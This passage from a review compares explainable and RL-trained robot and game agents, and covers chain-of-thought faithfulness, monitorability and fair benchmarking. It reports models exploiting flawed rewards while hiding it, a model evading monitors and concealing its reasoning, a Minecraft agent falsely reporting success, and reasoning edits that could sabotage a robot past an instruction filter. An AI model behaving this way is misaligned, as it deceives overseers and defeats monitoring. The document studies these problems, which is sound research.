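3. In another, it changes the instruction, and the model writes new reasoning from the wrong instruction.
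4. In the last, the instruction is wrong in the same way, but the researchers replace the reasoning with what the model writes when it receives the correct instruction and the current image.
5. Every condition gets 600 attempts. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
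| Wrong objects | The model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows have identical instructions and starting positions. Restoring the correct reasoning raised success by 48 percentage points and improved all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The camera image was compatible with all ten goals and only the inserted text named the right one, so the content of the reasoning must have influenced the movements.

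But the text didn't control them completely. Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It was 38 points lower. The wrong instruction may have affected the movements directly, and the conflict between the two texts may have impaired the model's performance. The researchers also inserted the text in a slightly different format from the model's own, and they didn't measure how that alone affected success.

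The second row matters most to someone supervising the robot. The reasoning text was altered to name the wrong objects, but the robot still did the right task three times out of four. A supervisor who trusted the text would usually have expected the wrong action. The researchers watched five recorded attempts from this condition. Three succeeded, and in the other two the robot went for the object named in the altered text.

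Editing a robot's written reasoning can correct its behavior or sabotage it. Zawalski and colleagues showed the benefit in 2024, when they let a person interrupt their robot once per attempt with a remark such as "the cup is tall" and had ChatGPT rewrite the robot's reasoning to fit. Success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Anyone else who can edit the reasoning before the robot acts on it could also change what the robot does, and a filter that checks only the user's instruction wouldn't detect the edit.

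### The same model, with gibberish

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested DeepThinkVLA too and came to a less favorable conclusion. They ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different texts in place of the model's reasoning, while leaving the instruction alone:

| Reasoning given to the robot | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
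| Names of objects wrong | 87% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

With so few episodes, all of these differences could be due to chance. Changing the text did change the gripper's command in about a fifth to a quarter of the altered steps, but gibberish did so about as often as reversing the robot's stated intention.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the robot's fingers moved in line with the model's written reasoning. After a stated intention to grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way 9.0% of the time and the wrong way 14.9%, and otherwise hardly moved. The cases without movement are weak evidence against the text, since a robot might intend to grasp a bowl that it hasn't reached yet. The wrong movements are stronger evidence. When the text stated an intention to release, the fingers closed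 nearly three times as often as they opened.

These results are compatible with most of what Trinh's group found. In an earlier run over all four groups of LIBERO tasks, putting the wrong objects in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points on the Goal tasks but only by 3 to 6 points on the others. The average drop of about 8 points would be hard to detect in 100 episodes, although the margin of error that Karnik and colleagues report for wrong object names allows a drop of only about 5 points. The two teams also edited the reasoning differently. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning probably helps select the object when nothing else in the scene does, and has little effect on when the fingers close.

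That would explain why better reasoning didn't improve the robot's performance. Karnik and colleagues built a monitor that predicts, as the model writes, whether its text will be wrong, and steers it towards better wording. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model. The robot's success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

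Other robots depend more heavily on their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model called GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. The model carried out the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never carried out the task in the instruction. Researchers therefore have to test each model to find out whether its stated reasoning explains the robot's movements.

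### Cars that brake when the text says so

Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, responded much better to the same monitor. In one scene it approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight, and it planned to accelerate. When Karnik and colleagues replaced that reasoning with a correct description, the car slowed down. The average distance between its best predicted route and the true one fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

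In 300 difficult simulated drives, the monitor more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. Collisions fell from 15.3% of drives to 10.7%. The researchers chose these drives because the original model strayed far from the route, which may exaggerate the benefit. Across all 888 drives, collisions fell from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. The monitor also makes each decision take about 81% longer.

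Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of the same family of driving models from before and after RL training. A person judged whether each explanation matched the picture. RL often improved the predicted route even when the explanation barely changed or got worse, which would be hard to account for if the route depended entirely on the explanation.

They then trained a critic to check the links from the image to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the route, and used its scores as a reward for RL. For example, if the reasoning is that the car should change lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, the critic checks that there is a tree, that a blocked road is a reason to change lanes, and that the route does change lanes. This training improved this kind of consistency by 4% over the best existing method and by 18% over training on route errors alone.

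A faithful explanation must be consistent with the car's route, but consistency isn't enough, because the car could choose the route by some other means and still write an explanation that matches it. Foutter and colleagues therefore also edited the pictures. If the car really leaves its lane because of the tree, it should stay in its lane when the tree is edited out. On a set of rare scenes edited this way, the newly trained model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading existing one.

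### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also ignore what a VLA writes and study its internal numbers. Language models provided most of the methods. At each moment, a layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection, in the hope that each pattern means something, such as "the gripper is closed". To steer the robot, researchers add one of these patterns, v, back into the network while it runs:

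h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If v really stands for a closed gripper, a positive α should make the robot close its fingers.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) lists several attempts of this kind, including one that used a sparse autoencoder to find interpretable steering directions in the Magma model and one that probed a VLA for an internal model of the world. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) and *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) also study how to steer robots through their models' internals. Steering has an advantage over a saliency map because it tests cause and effect. If the robot slows down when α rises, then v affects its speed. But v may also affect other things, so researchers' name for it can still be wrong.

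VLAs are also harder to study than language models. Because a language model outputs words, researchers can translate its internal numbers into words at every layer and see whether they make sense. They can't do this with a VLA, which outputs movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) adds that a robot can complete a task without any general understanding of it, so researchers shouldn't assume that its network contains clean, separate concepts. A VLA that completes its task when told to "do something" may have learned which movements go with which scene, and its network may contain no pattern for "stove".

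## What do games and computer tasks show?

Robot studies seldom compare hand-written rules, imitation and RL on the same test. Games make this comparison easier, because thousands of matches are easy to run and every agent plays by the same rules. RL won clearly in StarCraft II, while hand-written programs won in NetHack. In 2026, the most striking results in NetHack and Minecraft come from language models that write code. Developers now train the leading language models partly with RL, so these agents are only as explainable as the programs and reasoning they write.

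### StarCraft II: what RL added to imitation

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, is a neural network that takes a list of the visible units as input and chooses among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to predict the moves in recorded human games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They then trained it with RL for 44 days to win against a league of other agents, some of which were trained only to find its weaknesses.

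Both versions played anonymously against people on the game's official online ladder. The version trained only by imitation had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of ranked players. After RL, the agent's ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, all above 99.8% of players.

Imitation made this large gain possible. RL started from the imitation-trained network and penalized it for moving too far from human play, much as Xu and colleagues later kept their robot close to its VLA. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops does worse when it first builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Trial and error would almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to discover a good air strategy, so the agent had to learn one from human games.

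StarCraft suited RL because winning is an unambiguous reward and the agents could play each other as many times as computing power allowed. According to Vinyals and colleagues, earlier agents had not come close to the best human players, even with hand-written parts or superhuman reaction speeds.

### NetHack: when hand-written rules won

NetHack is a text-based game from 1987. The player explores more than 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and carries it back to the surface. A winning game can take over 100,000 steps, death is permanent, and each new game has a different dungeon.

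In 2021, a competition invited both hand-written programs and trained networks to play the game NetHack. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that hand-written programs took the first three places. The winner's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, a hybrid in which hand-written rules decided when to eat, explore or fight, and a network trained by RL handled only the fighting. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap at more than four times, perhaps because they didn't count the hybrid.

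The winning program, AutoAscend, has rules that anyone can follow. Its rules for food are:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the bag.
3. If the hero is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

A programmer who has read a guide to NetHack can write the prayer rule in a line of code. An RL agent has to discover it by happening to pray at the right moment, and the benefit to its score may come thousands of steps later. Hand-written programs could also keep track of a long-term plan and interrupt it when necessary, switching from exploring to fighting, or from fighting to emergency healing. Hambro and colleagues say that RL agents had difficulty learning such extended strategies. But the best hand-written entries often ran to many thousands of lines, so a reader could trace one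 decision but not predict a whole game.

The contest mostly rewarded surviving the early game. AutoAscend stayed on the first dungeon level until its hero reached experience level 8, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Its median score of 5,300 was only just above a beginner's, while winning human games average almost 7 million points. RL agents have the same problem with their reward, because winning is so rare that researchers train them on the game's score instead. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that raised their score while neglecting progress towards a win.

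Piterbarg and colleagues then copied a program into a network, the reverse of copying a network into a tree. They recorded a large set of AutoAscend's games and trained networks to imitate them, in some cases adding RL. The best network beat earlier neural agents by 127% when trained only on recordings and by 25% with RL added. It still scored below AutoAscend, and larger networks alone did not close the gap. In late 2024, *BALROG* (2024), a set of games for testing language models, still listed a hand-written program as the best NetHack agent, and *Syllabus* (2024) reported that RL trailed both hand-written programs and imitation.

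### Language models in the dungeon

Language models begin with much of the knowledge that RL agents lacked, because their training text includes material about NetHack. They still play badly if they have to choose every keystroke. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models a library of 78 Python skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. *BALROG* measures progress by how often human players who got equally far went on to win. On this scale, the skills raised the models' average from 0.69% to 1.98%. They also cut the cost of a game from $4.35 to $0.59, since each skill carries out many steps without calling the model.

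The skill library can't cover every situation. In one game, a guard wanted GPT-5 to drop its gold, but the library had no skill for that. After several failed attempts, the model dropped the gold with basic commands and went back to using skills. Models that could use both skills and basic commands made 95% as much progress as they did with skills alone, but cost more than twice as much to run.

Much stronger models get further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra, as the best published result for a single game. The paper's agent saves everything it observes in a log and writes code to search it. Using GPT-5.6, it reached 25.66% in its best first game. When it could consult its log across five games in a row, its best result averaged 24.5% and reached as high as 40.8%. An agent without the log averaged 13.5% on the same measure.

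These are the best results from several games, not typical ones. The five consecutive games also use the same random seed, so the agent may have benefited from having seen the dungeon before. None of these agents has won the game. It's unclear whether they outperform AutoAscend, because the 2021 contest ranked programs by score and Fox and colleagues compared their agent only with other language agents.

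### Minecraft: 2,783 readable programs

Researchers have long tested whether agents can obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that requires a series of tools and a lot of digging. Networks have learned to do this from images of the game, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports how much experience they needed. One learned from human play and then practiced with RL for 194,000 hours, while Dreamer 3 learned from scratch in 1,400 hours. Its successor, Dreamer 4, used 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practiced with RL inside its own learned model of the game, without playing the real one.

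A team of language agents has since finished the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four copies of Google DeepMind's coding agent in a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents divided up the work, kept shared notes and wrote 2,783 programs. They won in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths, at an estimated cost of $520.

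People can check many of the programs without knowing anything about the language model. To find the underground portal to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes that fly towards the portal, recorded their flight and calculated where the two lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 meters from the portal room. But spending one minute on each program would take 46 hours, longer than the run itself. The agents' messages also weren't always reliable. One program sent a message reporting a success that had not happened, and the agent corrected it two minutes later.

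This was a single run on the easy setting, reported by the model's developer. The agents received the state of the game as text, so the result isn't a win over networks that play from images. They used Mineflayer, a library whose search function can find blocks that no player has seen. They also read the dragon's internal state to learn how it behaves.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much hidden information helps agents, using a version of Minecraft built so that an agent's functions could use only what the agent had seen or touched. Under this restriction, three mid-sized language models obtained a diamond in 32% to 40% of games, compared with 76% to 94% when the functions could also use information about hidden blocks. The strongest model obtained a diamond in 72% of games without hidden information, a lower rate than any of the three weaker models achieved with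 it.

In the usual software, the function call `mineBlock("diamond_ore")` looks up a buried diamond and walks the agent to it, although the call looks like the start of a search. Hiding this information from the language model doesn't solve the problem, because in two models 70% to 98% of the score advantage returned when only the functions could use hidden blocks. A person who understands every line of the program can therefore still credit the agent with a search it never made.

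### Training on results that a program can check

Minecraft agents show what a trained language model can do with code. RL is one of the ways developers train such models to reason and use tools. It works well for tasks where a program can check the result, such as a math problem with a known answer or a software bug with a set of tests:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. In each one, it writes its reasoning and may call a tool, such as a search engine or a program it has just written. The tool's output becomes part of the text, and the model continues from there.
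2. A program checks each result and gives it a reward, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.
3. As with Fu and colleagues' robot programmer, training favors the attempts that beat the group's average.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successful attempts each get a weight of +0.75 and the other six each get −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. Because the reward depends only on the result, training makes the reasoning before a correct answer more likely even if the model didn't use that reasoning to reach it.

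Prompting changes only a model's instructions, while imitation and RL change its weights. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used RL to raise one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human-written solutions to copy. A smaller model reached 47.0% after its own RL training, but 72.6% when it instead learned to copy solutions from a larger DeepSeek model. The larger model had been trained with RL, so the smaller model's skill came indirectly from RL, as with trees copied from networks.

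Cupiał and colleagues compared all three approaches in NetHack, using two small language models. The table shows average progress on the *BALROG* scale:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, basic commands | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| RL, basic commands | 1.54% | 1.94% |
| Prompting, Python skills | 1.59% | 1.49% |
| Imitation, Python skills | 3.49% | 3.41% |
| RL, Python skills | 3.45% | 4.36% |
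| Imitation, then RL, Python skills | 4.46% | 5.25% |

For these small models, a library of readable skills helped about as much as RL with basic commands. With the skills available, RL beat imitation for Qwen and tied with it for Llama. Combining RL and imitation worked best, though this version also learned from 1,024 games played by a larger model. All these agents remain weak. The best averaged 1,016 points per game, far below AutoAscend's median of 5,300, although the two tests used different settings.

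The agents in the table chose their next action without writing any reasoning. A reader can see what the skill for exploring does, but not why the model chose to explore instead of fighting or fleeing.

### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a language model anything new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL mostly makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

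Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models did better than the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with many. For example, an original model with a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve about 99% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, while a trained model that always solves 80% of them and never solves the rest would stay at 80%. The training method offers a reason to expect this crossover, since the model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt.

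By contrast, Nvidia researchers reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a small model trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks could solve some problems the original model never solved in any number of attempts. Counting problems solved at least once can also overstate the original model's ability. For example, if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning as well as the answer, and the original models' advantage largely disappeared.

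Both sides may be right, because greater reliability at each step can look like a new ability over a whole task. An agent that can already do each of 20 steps, but gets each one right only 80% of the time, completes the task in about 1% of attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it completes the task in 82% of attempts. In NetHack, death is permanent, so an agent can't make 256 attempts and keep the best one.

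### Does the reasoning explain the action?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped that language agents would be a readable alternative to RL. The two approaches have partly merged, since language agents trained with RL still write out their plans and reasons in a chain of thought. Whether this text explains an agent's behavior depends on whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the agent actually chose its actions.

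In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer A. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models had been trained with RL to reason in writing.

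The same researchers measured how further RL affects faithfulness. Rewarding correct results made the model mention the hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. They also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let the models earn the reward without doing the work. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

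An incomplete explanation can still help a reader detect a particular kind of misbehavior. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader, who may be another AI model, can detect the behavior from the text. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor reading a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from later that year, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that RL at the scale used then had not made monitoring much harder.

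OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The score on one measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to the news site Forkast. Astra sometimes avoided OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

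OpenAI also says that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But to the extent that the flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

### When a model has to write things down

Written reasoning may be more trustworthy when a task is too hard to do without it. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so for a long calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of how it reaches the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by more than 40 researchers, including several from OpenAI, makes this case. It calls monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile",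 as Gizmodo recalled after Astra's release.

A model can follow a hint that says "the answer is A" without writing anything down. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the test with hints that took a long calculation to use, and the models nearly always showed in their reasoning that they had used the hint. The difficulty of using the hint matters, not the difficulty of the question, since the models in Anthropic's tests mentioned the simple hints less often when the questions were harder.

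OpenAI makes a similar argument about Astra. It found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning and concluded that the risk "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". But the company's technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, shows lower monitorability at most output lengths, not just in short answers.

The argument also gives little reason to think written reasoning explains robots' movements. The robot model that Karnik and colleagues tested didn't need its written reasoning to succeed, so there was no reason to expect the text to reveal how it chose its movements. Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when an agent is finding a software bug or planning many steps.

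A model's design can also reduce how much of its reasoning it needs to write down. According to Fortune (2026), Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Each extra pass lets the model do more of its reasoning internally. Some safety experts worried more about the example Astra would set than about Astra itself, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

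### What readable reasoning costs

Readable reasoning can make a model less accurate, which gives developers a reason to give it up. When DeepSeek trained a model by RL on results alone, the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance.

Reasoning that is easier to monitor may require more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more computation overall to reach the same result. Looped transformers, by contrast, appeal to developers because they could improve a network's performance without making it write more text.

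Keeping the text informative also means giving up a possible way to train the model. A developer who finds a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning could penalize the model for writing it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studying coding agents found that this can remove the plan from the text without stopping the cheating, and they recommended against putting such pressure on the reasoning. A company that follows this advice has to tolerate some ugly text to keep the reasoning useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that companies will accept these drawbacks individually. Fortune reports that he urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because even if OpenAI goes no further, "others might".

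## What would a fair comparison have to show?

To claim that an explainable policy matches reinforcement learning, researchers have to say on which tasks and how closely. A version they could test is that, on a named set of hard tasks, the explainable policy succeeds at most five percentage points less often than the best available RL policy, and that its explanations pass a test announced beforehand. If p_E and p_RL are the two success rates and δ is the margin, the performance condition is

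p_E > p_RL − δ.

The same policy has to match reinforcement learning's performance and be readable. Citing Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf lunar lander tree for its performance and their 32-leaf tree for its readability would not show that either tree meets both conditions.

The margin should depend on how serious a failure is. If the RL policy succeeds 90% of the time, a five-point margin allows the explainable policy 15 failures in 100 attempts instead of 10. At 99%, the same margin allows six failures instead of one, and few factories would consider the two policies equally good.

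### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

The lack of a statistically significant difference between two policies doesn't show that they are equally good. Suppose an RL policy succeeds in ten out of ten trials and an explainable policy in six out of ten. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

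An ordinary significance test assumes that the policies are equal until the data show otherwise, and a small experiment rarely produces enough data to do so. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes type-1 errors, which report an improvement that doesn't exist, from type-2 errors, which miss a real one. Most tests strictly limit only type-1 errors. Treating "not significant" as "equal" therefore relies on a low type-2 error rate, but that rate can be very high with 10 to 60 trials, which the paper gives as the usual range for robot arms.

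A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the explainable policy is worse by at least δ and requiring researchers to produce evidence against that. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for p_E − p_RL and check that its lower end is above −δ. A small or careless study then tends to fail instead of passing by default.

A perfect record can be weak evidence when it comes from few trials. Jia and colleagues reported that their coding agent succeeded in all ten trials on each of three tasks. The 95% interval for ten successes in ten trials runs from about 69% to 100%, because a policy with a true success rate of 69% would succeed ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). For 20 successes in 20 trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2%. It also cites an audit of results on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks, which found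 that many claimed improvements were not statistically significant.

Readers often can't do this calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that only 70 papers stated how many trials a success rate was based on. Definitions of success also varied. One paper counted a grasp as successful if the hand held the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another required half a second in simulation.

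### Tasks that neither side picked

Developers tend to test a method on tasks that suit it, as the makers of the robot programs did. For a fair comparison, an outside group should choose the tasks, and both sides should see examples but not the final test scenes.

The tasks also have to separate good policies from bad ones. If both policies fail every time, their equal scores don't show that the explainable one is just as good. Tasks that every policy passes have the same problem, as with the original LIBERO positions, where *GaP* and two VLAs were almost tied.

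Results from real robots are hard to compare across laboratories, but reproducible benchmarks are starting to appear. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kit costing about $1,050, with a small robot arm, two cameras and a light box that keeps the lighting constant. A program overlays the live camera image on a reference image so that the experimenter can place each object correctly. The benchmark has ten tasks, including folding a towel and shaking pepper a given number of times, with 500 demonstrations for training. Of the 90 fixed test scenes, 40 change something such as an object's color or the number of shakes. The best vision-language-action model tested, π0.5, succeeded in 54% of the familiar scenes and 35% of the changed ones.

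To check that the benchmark was reproducible, someone with no experience of it built a second copy at another location. On familiar scenes, four policies averaged 48% on the copy and 49% on the original. On changed scenes, they averaged 50% and 55%. This is encouraging, but the "no significant difference" problem applies here too. Each average for familiar scenes comes from 100 runs, so the true difference between the sites could be about 14 points in either direction. Huang and colleagues also left out tasks on which the policies had already done badly.

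The benchmark's results cover only imitation-trained policies, including VLAs, so they don't yet compare RL with anything. When the task was to press a button a new number of times, all seven policies scored zero, apparently because they lost count. A program can count with a simple loop, although it would still have to find the button. Because the test scenes are public, a fair comparison of RL with explainable programs would also need some new scenes that neither team had seen.

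Alternatively, outsiders could run the tests. In the benchmark RoboChallenge, researchers submit a policy and wait for someone else to try it on real robots. Huang and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because it slows development, but the delay is worthwhile for a comparison between rival camps.

### The same information and tools

A decision tree given exact object positions has an easier task than a network given pixels. Both should get the same sensors, and if one can use a ready-made object detector, the other should get its output too. Kunapuli and colleagues did something similar with their ball-catching drone by giving an RL policy only the inputs that the hand-written formula had.

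Fu and colleagues offer a good model for comparing programs. They gave human experts and language models the same functions at each level of help, so better tools can't explain the gap between them. A similar comparison could replace the experts with an RL policy that chooses among the functions the program calls. Both could then be tested again with only direct control of the arm, to show how much of the result comes from the functions.

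Prior knowledge is harder to equalize. A language model has been trained on robot manuals, and a VLA on thousands of hours of demonstrations, while an RL network may start with no prior training. The simplest rule is to let both sides use any publicly available pretrained model and count everything they add for the test. This would compare what engineers could build today, but it wouldn't show which training method would do better from an equal start.

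### How much the surrounding software can matter

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model sees and remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

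With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the visible notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
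|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The model did better in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first with maximum reasoning, and at a lower cost.

Comparing scores across harnesses can be badly misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how Sol improved with retained reasoning and condensed histories, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats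 Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol's score rose to 38.3%.

François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed a sensible rule that developers may not use a harness built for the benchmark but may use general settings available to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Robot researchers could do the same by testing each policy in both a common setup and the one its developers prefer.

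The example also matters for explainability because the higher score relies on reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. A contest that accepted only agents with readable memory would have to use something like the Standard harness, and Astra would lose over a third of its score. The two harnesses differ in more than readability, though, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of readable memory alone. Even the visible notes aren't easy to follow, because Astra wrote them in a shorthand it invented, with entries such as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)".

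### Equal budgets and equal tuning

A fair comparison would give each side the same robot time, human demonstrations, computing and engineering hours. Several of the comparisons of RL with imitation gave RL hours of extra practice and gave imitation none. Researchers should also report results at two or more resource levels, because the ranking may change. For example, a program might be ahead after an afternoon's work but fall behind an RL policy after a month's.

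Tuning can be just as unequal. If one team tries 200 settings and the other uses the defaults, the result partly measures effort. Both teams should have the same number of tries on practice scenes, then submit one policy each for the final test. Testing several policies and reporting only the best result inflates the score. If a developer tests four saved versions of a policy 25 times each, and each has a true success rate of 50%, the best of the four will score about 60% on average by luck alone.

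*Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) avoids choosing a winner this way. The study applies RL to four saved versions of the VLA for each training recipe and task, using RL to select the random noise from which the VLA generates its movements. RL searches only a restricted kind of noise, and the kind of noise affects the VLA's success rate even before RL. The study therefore measures the original policy with both ordinary and restricted noise, so that a change in the noise isn't mistaken for an effect of RL.

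### Measuring more than success

Evaluators need an exact definition of success before they start. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them counted the attempt as a failure and one as a success. They recommend having someone other than the writer of the criteria do the scoring, because this makes ambiguities easier to notice.

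Small changes in the room matter too. One of their shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After the lab was reorganized, it failed all eight attempts from the same starting positions. If the researchers had tested one policy before the reorganization and its rival afterward, they could easily have mistaken the effect of the reorganization for a difference between the policies. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a good safeguard. For each starting position, the robot runs every policy in random order before moving on to the next position, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running.

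A fair comparison would have to include throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, because RL most often beat imitation on speed. Jia and colleagues' agent built its block pyramid in all ten attempts but took 21.6 minutes on average, or about 2.8 pyramids an hour. A policy that took one minute per attempt and succeeded 90% of the time would build 54 an hour, yet it would rank below the agent on success rate alone.

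Time limits can also change a success rate. In a Toyota Research Institute study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator stopped each attempt at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to end the real ones. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulation's.

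Averages hide some of the worst behavior. In the same study, one policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time at turning a cup upside down in simulation, largely because the robot never moved from its starting pose in 89 of 200 attempts. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that a pancake-flipping policy completed the whole task in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time and had most of its trouble picking the pancake up afterwards. Evaluators should record each stage separately, along with dangerous events. Detecting rare accidents takes many trials. If a robot has no accident in 960 attempts, its true accident rate could still be about 0.3%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

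### How many trials?

The number of trials needed for each policy is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_E(1 − p_E) + p_RL(1 − p_RL)] / (δ + p_E − p_RL)².

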